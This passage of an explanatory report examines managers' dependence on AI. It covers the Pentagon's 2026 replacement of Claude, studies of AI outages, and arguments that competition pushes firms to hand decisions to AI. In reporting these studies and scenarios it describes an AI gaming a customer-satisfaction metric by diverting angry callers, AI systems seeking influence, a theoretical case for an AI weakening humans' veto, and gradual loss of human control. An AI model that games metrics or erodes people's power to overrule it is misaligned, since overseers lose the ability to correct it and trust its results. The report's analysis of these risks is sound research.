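This is a theory, and the paper does not test it on managers, as Nordqvist (2026) points out in *AI shortcuts may weaken managers' judgment, researchers warn*. Some evidence from other research fits parts of it. Workers told Lee and colleagues that lack of time was one reason they did not think critically. In the aviation research, accountability helped students but made no significant difference to professional pilots, so the second path may be less dependable than the theory suggests.

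Time pressure and accountability can also occur together. Pete Dusché, a leadership consultant who reviewed the study for Dunham, thought it a mistake to treat them as a trade-off. A chief executive preparing for an imminent board meeting is short of time and will have to justify herself to the directors. The theory is clearer about the effect of each condition alone than about their combined effect on a manager.

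AI's explanations may weaken the second path. Lindebaum and colleagues expect managers to learn by filling the gaps in what AI can explain. But current models can produce fluent reasons for almost any recommendation, so a manager who has to justify a decision can ask the AI to write the justification. The board would then receive a better memorandum, even though the manager had thought no harder about the decision. Nordqvist suggests asking whether the person responsible can explain the decision without the system's help. A board could do this by questioning the manager in person, without papers.

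### Ability after long use

These studies examined decisions that people made while they had access to AI, or what people said about those decisions. None measured what executives could do on their own after using AI for years. The executives in the Nvidia experiment consulted ChatGPT once, the recruiters worked for about an hour, and Lee and colleagues surveyed each worker once. The leaders who told BCG that their organisations were losing skills were giving their impressions.

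Dell'Acqua's experiment nearly had the design needed to measure loss of skill. The recruiters judged their first four applications without AI, which gave a baseline for each group. If they had also judged a few without AI at the end, the experiment could have compared their unaided judgement before and after, although an hour is too short for much skill to fade and four applications are too few to score one person reliably.

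A large company could run a longer version on its own managers. The managers would first forecast next quarter's sales of thirty products without AI. A randomly chosen half of them could then use AI for their forecasts over the next two years, after which everyone would forecast without it again. The company would need to repeat the unaided forecasts over several quarters both before and after the two years, because a recession could skew all thirty at once. Sales figures arrive within three months, so the company could score every forecast, but it could not do the same for acquisitions, where the skill matters most.

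## The Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026

In 2026 the leaders of the US Department of Defense ordered their whole organisation to stop using Claude, the AI model made by Anthropic. Staff had come to rely on Claude, which they had used on classified work since late 2024, and they had about six months to replace it. Large organisations rarely attempt this in public, and none of the managers in the experiments described above had to give up an AI system they relied on. The case is therefore informative, even though most of the evidence comes from officials, contractors and anonymous sources talking to reporters.

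Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic argued that current models were too unreliable for such weapons and that mass surveillance could violate civil rights. The Pentagon thought the law and the military should settle such questions, not a supplier. A senior official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) said the limits left large grey areas and that negotiating individual uses was unworkable. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms on 26 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally determined on 3 March that Claude was a supply-chain risk, and on 6 March the Pentagon ordered Claude's removal within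 180 days. CDR Salamander's *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (2026) notes that a California judge ruled in August that one of the Pentagon's two designations was unlawful retaliation. An appeals court upheld the other in September. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court was likely to rehear the case.

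### How the leaders noticed

Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the department's research and technology, has described when its leaders saw how much they depended on Claude. After US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, Anthropic asked Palantir, the software company that hosted Claude on secure military networks, whether the raid had involved its model. According to *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026), Anthropic called the question routine, but the Pentagon and Palantir took it as a sign that they might lose access. Michael wondered what would happen if the software went down or refused a request during the next operation. He took the problem to Hegseth, and he recalled "a whoa moment for the whole leadership" when they realised they had no alternative.

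Michael told this story on a podcast during the dispute, and it supports his side. But other evidence also points to heavy dependence. Until recently, Claude had been the only AI model that the department authorised for classified work, and the military kept using it in the war on Iran after Hegseth designated it a risk.

In a statement quoted by Defense One (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called two of the department's threats "inherently contradictory". He said that officials were threatening to label the company a security risk, and also to force it to drop its safeguards under the Defense Production Act, which implied that Claude was essential to national security. But a supplier can be both essential and a risk, because losing an essential supplier does the most damage. This does not settle whether the designation was lawful.

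According to Michael, the leaders learned of the problem from a chance question by the supplier, more than a year after Claude had reached the classified networks. They could have found out earlier by asking how many models the department had authorised for that work. The accounting firm that switched off its software would also have discovered its problem years earlier if it had asked a simple question.

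### Seven months to replace one model

Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* cites a source close to Palantir who said that installing a different model was the easy part. Replacing what people had built around Claude was slower work. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which provides intelligence analysis and helps select targets, ran on prompts and workflows that developers had written with Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, so Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the system. Developers elsewhere in the Pentagon stood to lose the agents they had made to sift through large amounts of data.

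Each replacement also had to pass a security review. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated in a Reuters report carried by Air Force Times that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months.

One official told Reuters that, in the meantime, staff were sometimes searching large datasets by hand, using programs such as Microsoft Excel, when they would previously have asked Claude. This is the closest thing to public evidence of how well the department can work without Claude. Some staff could evidently still do some of the work, but the official did not say how long it took, how many mistakes they made or how many questions they stopped asking because finding the answers had become too much trouble.

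Other staff put off the change. A Pentagon technologist described colleagues "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still building new workflows with Claude, so they were becoming more dependent on it during the phase-out. The chief information officer of another federal agency planned to delay in the hope of a settlement. Each had a reason to wait, since a settlement would have made the rebuilding a waste of time, but a department where everyone waits will not be ready by the deadline.

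The pace varied between units. A colonel told Rozouvan and Barton, in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*, that the Marine Corps had decided by 20 March not to use Claude in Maven. That month the head of the Pentagon's digital and AI office said work on several replacement models had begun, according to heise online's *Pentagon begins replacing Anthropic, OpenAI AI services ready*. On 10 September Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago", Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

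The BBC reported on 5 October that the department had stopped using Claude, which it had originally planned to remove by the end of August, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), from the Korean outlet iNews24. The BBC's sources said that Claude had remained in use until early October, including for operations against Iran, according to *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026), from the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk. For some military work, this is later than Michael's remarks suggest. Both accounts could be true only if this work ran outside Maven. Neither is clearly more reliable, because Michael spoke on the record but had reason to present the move as nearly finished, and the BBC's sources were anonymous.

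The whole process took about seven months, well under Saunders's estimate. He may have been describing normal procedure, but the department was in a hurry and had already begun bringing other AI companies into its classified networks. Reviewers may also have checked the new systems less thoroughly. The department has not published enough to tell.

Conditions for replacing Claude were also favourable. Staff could keep using it during the switch, rival models of similar quality were available to buy, and the department had an enormous budget.

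### What several suppliers can and cannot fix

The department's leaders concluded that they had relied too much on one supplier. In March Michael said, "I need redundancy." In September he said that depending on a single model would have been a mistake even without the dispute, because the model might have fallen behind its rivals. The department made agreements with OpenAI, xAI and Google.

Michael said that the move had "been great", that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, and that they found xAI's Grok far faster than both. A contractor had told Reuters in the spring that Claude was the best model and that Grok often answered the same query inconsistently. Michael had a decision to defend, and people who had built things with Claude had a reason to prefer it. The models had also changed between the two statements. A test of each model on the same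 military tasks would be better evidence than either opinion, but the department has not published one.

Having several suppliers reduces the department's dependence on each one, because it can bargain harder and has an alternative if one company withdraws. But a second model is a fallback only for work that already runs on it. An office that builds all its agents on ChatGPT would face the same rebuilding as before if it lost ChatGPT, even if the department also paid for Grok.

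Different models can also fail at the same time. *AIDA* (Wu, 2026) catalogues AI outages between January 2025 and October 2026. Of the outages that interrupted developers' work and had a stated cause, 27% came from a cloud service that the AI company depended on. This figure is rough because 95% of the companies' status reports gave no cause, but it suggests that an organisation using three models on one cloud may have less redundancy than it expects.

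An organisation can depend on a supplier it has no contract with. The Pentagon ordered its contractors to find out how much they relied on Anthropic's products, which suggests that it did not already know. Britain's Ministry of Defence gets Anthropic's models mainly through Palantir, according to an expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026). A decision in Washington could therefore disrupt the work of a ministry that had no part in the dispute.

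None of these purchases affects skill dependence. The department replaced one AI model with others, so for most tasks it never had to find out whether its analysts could work without AI, and no public evidence shows whether they could. One official told Vincent about an "edict" barring members of the official's own team from the office if they bring in a product they haven't run through AI at least once. The aim was to make staff learn to use AI, which is a skill they need. Staff can comply by writing an analysis themselves and then asking AI to criticise it, or by having AI write the whole thing. If everyone complies, the official will never see what the team can do without AI.

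Even people who have kept their skills may not keep up with the workload without AI. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems, which had some AI but did not let staff build agents or use AI in their inboxes. This is one person's impression, but if a team has taken on twelve times as much work because of AI, going back to the old methods would leave most of it undone, however skilled the team is. A plan for losing AI therefore needs to specify which work will stop.

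The change of model may also have affected what commanders knew. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that the department used Claude more like a chatbot than an independent agent. Claude turned masses of data into readable intelligence and could not fire a weapon. People who rely on such summaries have information dependence, and a new model may leave out things that the old one included. For example, if Claude's daily summary would have mentioned unusual traffic near a bridge and its replacement's summary did not, a commander who read only the summary would not know that anything was missing. The department could have compared the two models' summaries of the same reports while both were available, but it has not said whether it did.

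### Knowing the old model's mistakes

Kahn expected that replacing Claude would somewhat raise the risk of automation bias while users got to know the new model. Every model makes its own mistakes, and people who use one for months learn which answers to double-check. After a switch, they keep checking for the old model's mistakes while the new one makes different ones. The most exposed would be the heaviest users, who had built the most elaborate workflows and knew Claude's weaknesses best.

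An invented example shows how a better model could cause an analyst to miss more mistakes for a while. The analyst reviews 1,000 AI summaries, of which 100 contain a mistake. The model has confused two dates in 80 of them and two military units in the other 20. The analyst has learned to check dates and catches 90% of the date mistakes but only 20% of the unit mistakes, which means catching 76 in total and missing 24. The new model makes only 60 mistakes in 1,000 summaries, but 50 involve units and 10 involve dates. With the same habits, the analyst catches 19 and misses 41.

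The analyst's detection rate has dropped from 76% to about 32%, although the analyst is as skilled and careful as before. A sample of the new model's mistakes would help, and the organisation could collect one by thoroughly checking a few hundred of the model's summaries before anyone relied on them. More effort at the usual checks or a longer record with the old model would not help much.

Kahn made this prediction in March, and nobody has published data on whether it came true. It seems likely to apply well beyond the Pentagon, because AI companies often update their models and users may not notice. It also complicates Michael's remedy, because staff who switch between three models get less practice with each one's mistakes. But they can also compare the models' answers, and people who have seen several models fail in different ways may trust all of them less.

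### When AI suddenly becomes unavailable

The Pentagon has published no measurements of its staff's work before and after the removal. Economists have used outages and bans as natural experiments to measure the effects of losing AI in other settings. Because these events interrupt access for reasons unrelated to how people's work is going, it is easier to attribute a change in the work to the loss of AI.

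Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks from 1 April 2023. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) used public records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to compare how activity changed in Italy with how it changed in Austria, France and Spain. The study followed more than 36,000 users across the four countries.

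Less experienced Italian programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days of the ChatGPT ban, and the quality of their work rose as well. The effect then shrank. Experienced programmers' overall output did not change systematically, though they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that less experienced programmers had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes. They cite research by Kabir and colleagues in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were wrong, and people shown the wrong answers overlooked the errors 39% of the time.

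This result is weak evidence about the effects of losing AI now. Current models are far better at programming, so a beginner who lost one today would probably produce much less. The Italian programmers had had access to ChatGPT for only about four months, so their skills had little time to fade. The study also covered only four working days of the ban. GitHub Copilot, another AI programming tool, remained available, and some people seem to have used virtual private networks to get round the ban.

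The effect also depends on what researchers measure. *Beyond Code* (2025) studied the same ban and the return of access, and found that regaining access raised knowledge sharing among programmers by 9.6%. A programmer might therefore write more code without ChatGPT but help colleagues less.

Investors also trade markedly less when ChatGPT is down, according to research by Cheng, Lin and Zhao that *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises. The drop is larger for companies with recent news, which fits the idea that investors use ChatGPT to make sense of new information. Lower volume does not necessarily mean that investors traded worse. Some may have avoided bad trades because they could not get an answer, and others may have traded the next day.

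Wu's study, from November 2026, is the most recent and covers much better models. Wu studied people who run automated trading programs on Ethereum, a public blockchain. The blockchain records both the release of a new program and every trade it makes, so Wu could separate an AI outage's effect on writing programs from its effect on running them. The table shows the estimated effect of an eight-hour outage at OpenAI or Anthropic on the number of accounts releasing a new trading program, where 1 is the normal level.

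| Day | Accounts releasing a program | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the outage | 0.67 | 0.49 to 0.92 |
| One day later | 0.82 | 0.57 to 1.17 |
| Two days later | 0.66 | 0.51 to 0.86 |
| Three days later | 1.23 | 0.90 to 1.69 |

Releases fell by about a third on the day of the outage. Wu interprets the rise on the third day as delayed work being finished. This is plausible, but the interval includes 1, which means no change, so the rise could be due to chance. Over the four days, releases were about 15% below normal, with an interval from almost zero to 31%. The same accounts released other kinds of program as often as usual, so a general internet problem is an unlikely explanation. Trading by existing programs barely changed during outages, and the most common kind, exploiting price differences, stayed at 99% of its normal level.

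Developers had used AI to write the trading programs, but the programs did not need an AI model to make a trade, so they kept running. Similarly, if a finance department has used AI to write an ordinary forecasting program, its forecasts will continue during an outage, although nobody may be able to change the program. The forecasts will stop if the department instead sends its figures to an AI model every morning and asks for a forecast.

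Using AI can also leave people better at their jobs after they lose access to it. Wu cites a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it went down, apparently because they had learned from its suggestions. Talking to customers probably gave them plenty of practice in applying what they learned, which an executive who signs a finished memorandum does not get.

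Short interruptions cannot show how much skill people have lost. A developer who expects the AI to be back by the afternoon has good reason to do something else until then, even if she could write the program by hand. Wu's figures therefore show that developers prefer to work with AI, and perhaps that some need it, but they don't distinguish preference from need. To tell these apart, researchers would have to observe people who could neither postpone the work nor switch to another model, and check the quality of what they produced.

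An outage also ends before people have to relearn anything. If AccComp's accountants had lost their program for eight hours in 2015, they would have waited for it to come back, and the outage would have revealed almost nothing about the two years of relearning ahead. The Pentagon's staff lost Claude for much longer, but they could use other models.

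## Why competition could make firms hand decisions to AI

When the Pentagon gave up Claude, it switched to other AI models instead of working without AI. A company in that position would have another reason to keep using AI, because its competitors would still be using it. Several writers argue that competition will lead companies to hand more and more decisions to AI, including those of senior managers, even if everyone involved would rather keep people in charge.

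### The argument

The argument has four premises:

1. AI becomes better, faster and cheaper than people at a growing share of business decisions.
2. Companies that let AI act without waiting for human approval therefore do better than companies that make it wait.
3. Other companies have to copy them or lose business.
4. As people stop making decisions, they lose the skill, the information and the position they would need to take those decisions back.

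If all four are true, leaders end up with nominal oversight and cannot easily turn it back into meaningful oversight.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave an early version of this argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). He notes that trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure and badly for the things people actually want, and he expects machine learning to widen the gap. Suppose a phone company uses AI to raise customer satisfaction, which it measures with a survey after each call. The AI might raise the score by sending angry callers to a line that has no survey, and the director in charge would see a success. Christiano thinks people will fix such problems for a while, until the systems become too complicated for human reasoning to correct. He expects countries that slow their adoption of AI to fall behind economically and militarily. Leaders may then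 discover that "despite their nominal authority they don't actually have control" over their institutions. He also fears that some AI systems will seek influence for themselves, but the argument about competition does not depend on this.

Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, told a similar story about companies in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In it, software firms sell a "management assistant" that reads a company's cash flows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find it can run their staff directly, and some companies replace even their chief executives. Companies that automate less fall behind. The automated ones trade mostly with each other, in what Critch calls the production web, and their overwhelmed boards can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or only appeasing them. In another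 version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and the result is the same. Critch concludes that fixing one company or one AI system would not be enough, because competition would push another into its place. His story ends in human extinction, but companies could come to depend on AI without the many further steps that outcome requires.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument to governments and culture. They think companies have had to take some account of people's interests because they needed people's labour. Employees can refuse an instruction, strike or resign, and replacing them with AI removes this check. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies with strict human oversight to be at a significant disadvantage, because AI will work too fast and on too large a scale for people to follow. They also describe "anticipatory disinvestment",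 in which companies stop training people for a task once they expect AI to take it over. This would worsen the shortage of future leaders who can check AI, and it could begin before AI can do the task well.

Human review becomes the slow step because AI gets faster and people don't. For example, if an AI system takes one minute to work out a price change and a manager takes 30 minutes to check it, each change takes 31 minutes. If a new model halves the AI's time, the company saves half a minute, or less than 2%. A rival that has dropped the check can change prices twice as fast as before.

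An acquisition, by contrast, takes lawyers, lenders and regulators months, so a week of careful review by the chief executive adds little delay. The argument is therefore strongest for quick, frequent decisions such as pricing and advertising, and weaker for most decisions that reach a board. That could change if business as a whole speeds up. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that once AI-managed operations set the pace, companies need still more AI just to keep up. If competitors revise their products every week, a board that meets every two months will be discussing decisions that have already taken effect.

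Taking decisions back is harder than handing them over. Suppose a retailer lets AI choose its suppliers for five years and then wants its buyers to choose again. Its remaining buyers are out of practice, factories no longer call them about late deliveries, and most of the other buyers' jobs are gone. Depending on an AI supplier, as the Pentagon does, would add to the difficulty. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares an economy that relies on AI in this way to one that relies on a power grid, which nobody can switch off without immense cost.

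Christiano and Critch wrote stories about possible futures, and Kulveit and colleagues wrote a conceptual paper. None of them measured whether companies that delegate more to AI do better, or whether their managers lose the ability to take over.

### Skill as a stock that runs down

The evidence that organisations forget is better. Linda Argote and her colleagues studied American shipyards that built Liberty cargo ships during the Second World War. The yards needed less labour per ship as they gained experience, but recent experience helped much more than old experience, and their estimate implied that a yard lost about a quarter of its know-how every month. Peter Thompson later reanalysed the shipyard data and found much slower forgetting. Lanier Benkard studied Lockheed's TriStar airliner, whose production slowed in the 1970s, and estimated that Lockheed lost about 4% of its know-how a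 month, or nearly 40% a year.

These studies covered factories, where some of the know-how probably left with workers who lost their jobs. Nobody has measured how quickly executives lose skill, and they may lose it more slowly because they keep making other decisions. But the studies do support treating an organisation's skill as something that declines without practice.

Economists have begun to apply this idea to AI. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) uses an equation from Caosun and Aral in which skill moves towards a level set by how much of the work people still do without AI. A simple yearly version, with an invented loss rate of 20%, is:

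next year's skill = 0.8 × this year's skill + 0.2 × the share of decisions people still make

Skill starts at 1. If a company hands 90% of its decisions to AI, skill after one year is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.82. The table compares this with a company that hands over half of its decisions.

| Years after the change | Skill if AI makes 50% of decisions | Skill if AI makes 90% of decisions |
|---|---|---|
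| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Long run | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The savings from AI arrive at once, but much of the loss of skill comes later, so the decision to delegate depends on how far ahead managers look. *The Capability Transfer* assumes that they look about three years ahead and discount the future by 33% a year. At that rate, everything after the third year makes up only about 37% of the value of a steady income. At the 10% rate it uses for workers, those later years make up about 74%. A manager could therefore approve more delegation to AI than workers would think wise, even if both agreed on the facts.

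In Caosun and Aral's model, some of AI's usefulness depends on the user's judgement, so a loss of skill also makes the AI less productive. *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (2026) reports their finding that relying heavily on AI can raise output at first but lower it in the long run. It also reports Bondi and Johnson's finding that standard productivity figures can overstate AI's long-term benefits because they leave out changes in workers' skill.

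These results depend on the assumptions. In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), AI makes people less skilled in the long run, but productivity falls only under certain conditions. The loss of skill follows from the model's assumption that help from AI replaces human effort.

Companies with the same AI could also end up relying on it to different degrees. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) models people who delegate more when AI does better than they do. Their unused skill fades, which makes AI look better still. Whether they end up relying on it completely can depend on how skilled and how reliant they were at the start. Lambiotte found that two groups with the same average skill and the same level of AI use can move in opposite directions, depending on how expertise is divided between the people who use AI and those who don't. A company that tracks only its average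 skill could therefore miss which way it is heading.

### Who pays when the AI fails

A company may be right to let its staff lose skill if replacing that skill costs less than keeping it. In another invented example, the company above that hands over 90% of its decisions saves $3 million a year by doing so. Each year there is a 2% chance that the AI fails badly. Fully skilled staff would prevent all the damage, while staff with no skill would prevent none of it, and the company would lose $100 million. Between these extremes, the damage is proportional to the skill staff have lost.

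In the long run, staff skill falls from 1 to 0.1, so a failure costs $90 million. With a 2% chance of failure each year, the expected cost is $1.8 million a year. Delegating saves the company $3 million a year, which leaves it $1.2 million ahead and gives it a sound reason to delegate.

Now suppose the failure also hurts customers, suppliers and lenders, and the total loss, including the company's, could be as much as $300 million. The expected harm is then 2% of $270 million, or $5.4 million a year. This exceeds the $3 million saving, so delegating does more harm than good overall, even though it benefits the company.

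A review after three years would not find the problem, because skill is still 0.56 and the expected harm to everyone, about $2.6 million, is less than the saving. A year later, the expected harm is about $3.2 million.

The result is also sensitive to how often the AI fails. If the chance of failure were 1% a year, the expected harm to everyone would be $2.7 million in the long run, and delegating would be worthwhile for society too. Companies rarely know whether the chance is 1% or 2%, and they would need a very long record to find out.

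The company in this example would delegate even if it had no rivals. Competition matters when a company wants to protect outsiders at its own expense. If it sells a million products a year, keeping people in practice adds $3 to the cost of each, and customers who can't see the benefit may buy from a cheaper rival. A law that made companies pay for all the harm would give them a reason to keep people in practice, but if the harm came to $300 million, a company worth $100 million could not pay for all of it.

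### Leaders have always depended on staff

Chief executives depended on other people long before AI. Most could not audit their own accounts or write their own software, and nobody thinks this means they have lost control of their companies. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the goals, the rules and who is in charge, and it does not count dependence alone as disempowerment. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use AI chatbots, similarly holds that deferring to AI is not in itself a problem. Christiano concedes that the early stages of his scenario look much like the ordinary difficulty of getting employees or managers to act in their employer's interest.

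Leaders already depend on their staff, so dependence is neither new nor always bad, but depending on staff has some safeguards that depending on AI may lack. A chief executive who doubts her finance director can ask the head of sales, an auditor or a former colleague, who probably don't share the director's blind spots. If the same AI model prepares the accounts, the sales forecast and the audit, one mistake can affect all three. She can also replace a finance director who leaves with one who learned the job at another company, but not if every company has stopped training them.

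AI also has the advantage of being much easier to test than staff. A company can give an AI system a thousand past valuations and count its mistakes, but it could not realistically test a finance director this way. A leader who runs such tests, and keeps some sources of information that do not come from the AI, may know more about its weaknesses than she knew about her staff's.

Christiano has also used the comparison with staff to argue the opposite. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he imagined delegating work to 100 billion AI employees. Together they would be much more powerful than the humans who hired them, and almost none of those doing the work would want to reverse the change. A chief executive who can dismiss one director could not dismiss a workforce that ran everything and had no replacement. The comparison fits a whole economy better than a single firm, which could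 still buy another company's AI.

A company might try to stay in charge by letting AI advise but not decide. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that this protection weakens over time. A system that can only give advice gains power as its good advice leads the user to stop second-guessing it. A safety check before launch could correctly find that no single answer would do much harm, but miss the influence the system would have after two years of giving good advice.

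### Whether careless companies would lose

Mistakes also put companies at a competitive disadvantage. If a retailer lets AI set its prices and the AI keeps selling stock below cost, the retailer will notice within weeks, and rivals that supervise their AI better will take its customers. Companies do better by delegating more only while the gains exceed the cost of the errors. Where errors are frequent and show up quickly, competition should favour companies that supervise AI well.

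Competition is much less effective at preventing rare failures. If 100 companies stopped keeping people in practice and each had a 2% chance of failure a year, about 82 would get through ten years without a failure, and each of those would have saved $30 million. Investors would reasonably conclude that more careful rivals were wasting money. If most of the companies also used the same AI model, they might all fail in the same year, and their earlier record would give little warning.

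Early adopters may also keep people involved for longer than the argument implies. *Who's in Charge?* predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. As long as these teams do better than AI by itself, competition gives companies a reason to keep skilled people. However, in Dell'Acqua's study, recruiters with the better AI systems already did worse on their narrow task than the AI would have done alone.

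### AI as a teacher

AI can also help people keep their skills. A chief executive can ask it to explain a valuation, argue against the purchase or give her practice cases with known outcomes. Few human tutors could do this on demand. As in the experiments on students and programmers, the effect on her skills would depend on whether she asked for explanations or finished work. The economic models above mostly leave out what people learn from AI, so they may overstate how quickly skills fade.

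Teaching takes time, and a company under pressure has limited reason to pay for it. In the invented example, suppose that training kept long-run skill at 0.5 instead of 0.1. The company's expected cost would fall from $1.8 million to $1 million a year, so it would pay up to $800,000 for the training. The expected harm to everyone would fall from $5.4 million to $3 million, so the training would be worth up to $2.4 million to society. A company that considered only its own costs would turn down a $1.5 million training programme.

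Reliable AI also gives people little practice at coping with its failures. In the model in *Managing the Human Fallback*, workers learn partly by stepping in when the AI cannot do the job. The amount they learn is proportional to the share of cases in which the AI fails multiplied by the share in which it works. For an AI that fails in 10% of cases, that is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. For one that fails in 2%, it is 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.02, so staff would learn less than a quarter as much from working alongside the better system. A company could simulate failures to give staff more practice, as airlines do.

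### If the AI can be trusted

Losing the ability to take over from AI would matter much less if it reliably did what leaders wanted, warned them when it was unsure and gave back control when they asked. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people might keep control of what they care about without directly controlling AI. Shareholders are already in a similar position, since few could run the company they own. This argument applies the case for rational deference to whole companies.

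After Critch published his story, Christiano asked why an AI chief executive that shared its shareholders' aims would not tell the board that things were going wrong. He thought that AI companies could compete hard and still spend their profits on what their owners wanted, just as people do, and that protecting human values would cost them very little. Critch answered that the board would already have told the AI to stop checking in, because meetings slowed the company down. The AI might warn that it would then follow the board's wishes less closely, and the board would tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board would prefer all companies to slow down, but the boards would have no agreement to do so, and antitrust law might prevent one.

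Their disagreement is largely about how much it costs to consult people. If a monthly board meeting costs a company 0.1% of its profits, most companies can afford it and Christiano is probably right, but few could afford one that costs 20%. Nobody has measured this cost, and it is likely to be much lower for a decision about closing a factory than for one about changing a price.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) raises a different doubt that does not depend on competition. It treats a human veto as an obstacle to an AI system, whatever the system's goal. It could therefore be rational for a single AI meant to serve people's welfare to weaken their power to overrule it. This result is theoretical, and developers might be able to build AI that values being corrected. But the result implies that good intentions in an AI system would not by themselves preserve a leader's ability to overrule it.

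People could also lose bargaining power. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models what people can obtain from AI systems in return for cooperating with them. In the model, people get a larger share of the value of their cooperation when several AI systems compete for it. But that value falls to zero once the AI systems no longer need people, however many systems there are. Similarly, a skilled buyer can get a better salary if three retailers want to hire her, but not if all three have stopped needing buyers.

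Someone also has to check whether the AI deserves trust. Specialist auditors could do this for many companies at once, so chief executives would not have to, just as passengers don't have to inspect the aircraft. But the auditors would need to keep the skill that the companies had given up.

### Whether people would resist

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks such scenarios leave out most of how societies behave. His paper *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* for including only feedback that makes matters worse. He points out that people interpret what is happening to them, form coalitions and fight back, and that earlier technologies did not simply overwhelm society. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. He therefore expects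 conflict and reversals rather than a steady increase in dependence.

Jedlička also stresses that beliefs about the future can change it, as when depositors who expect a bank to fail all withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Expecting a company to depend on AI could make that dependence more or less likely. If junior analysts believe AI will soon do all valuations, they may not bother to learn how to do them, and the company will come to need the AI. But if their professional body believes the same thing, it may require every member to value a company unaided once a year.

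*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a legal form for businesses run by AI agents, similarly replies to Kulveit and colleagues that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that companies enriched by AI will use their money to influence politics and public opinion, and that states that tax AI instead of workers will have less reason to listen to citizens. In one version of Critch's story, countries with strict rules have to loosen them or fall behind.

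Jedlička's criticism convincingly challenges the idea that dependence is inevitable, but it helps a single company less, because resistance also has to change what rivals do. A rule that binds every competitor can do that. For example, all airlines in a country have to pay for simulator sessions, so none loses passengers to a domestic rival that skips them. Similarly, if every company had to keep its staff in practice, they would all bear the same extra $3 per product in the example above. Foreign competitors might still avoid this cost, which is the weakness Critch identifies.

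Regulators would also need to know how much decision-making firms had handed to AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision.

### AI with a title

A few organisations have given AI a seat on the board or an executive title, but little real authority. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, announced that it had put an algorithm called VITAL on its board. VITAL assessed biotechnology companies, but it was not legally a director and the firm treated it as an observer. In 2024 International Holding Company, an Abu Dhabi conglomerate, added an AI called Aiden Insight to its board as a non-voting observer.

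In 2022 the Chinese games company NetDragon named an AI system called Tang Yu as the rotating chief executive of a subsidiary. The company said the system would speed up processes and supply data to support decisions, a much smaller role than the title suggests. In 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI "minister" for public procurement called Diella, but the official decree made Rama responsible for it.

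Anthropic gave Claude practical authority in 2025 when it let the model run a small shop for its staff. Toner recounts in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* that Claude started selling metal cubes at a loss because it had not looked up what they cost. It sometimes told customers to send payments to an address it had made up. It also told an employee that it would be waiting by the shop in a navy blazer and a red tie. Current models are far more capable, so the episode is weak evidence of how well AI would run a shop now. But poor advice to a board about an acquisition would be harder to notice than these obvious mistakes, and would cost far more.

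An AI system's title is a bad guide to how much a company has delegated to it. A system named as a non-voting observer may have no influence, while one with no title may in effect choose the company's suppliers because a manager approves everything it recommends.

### Companies that build AI

AI developers come closest to the conditions the argument describes. They compete fiercely, they use the best models before anyone else, and they need skilled people to supervise those models. For *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53 of them and analysed 200,000 sessions with its programming tool, Claude Code.

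Staff said they used Claude in 59% of their daily work, up from 28% a year earlier, and that it made them about 50% more productive. More than half said they could fully delegate at most 20% of their work. Staff mostly handed over tasks that were easy to check, unimportant or boring, and kept high-level design for themselves.

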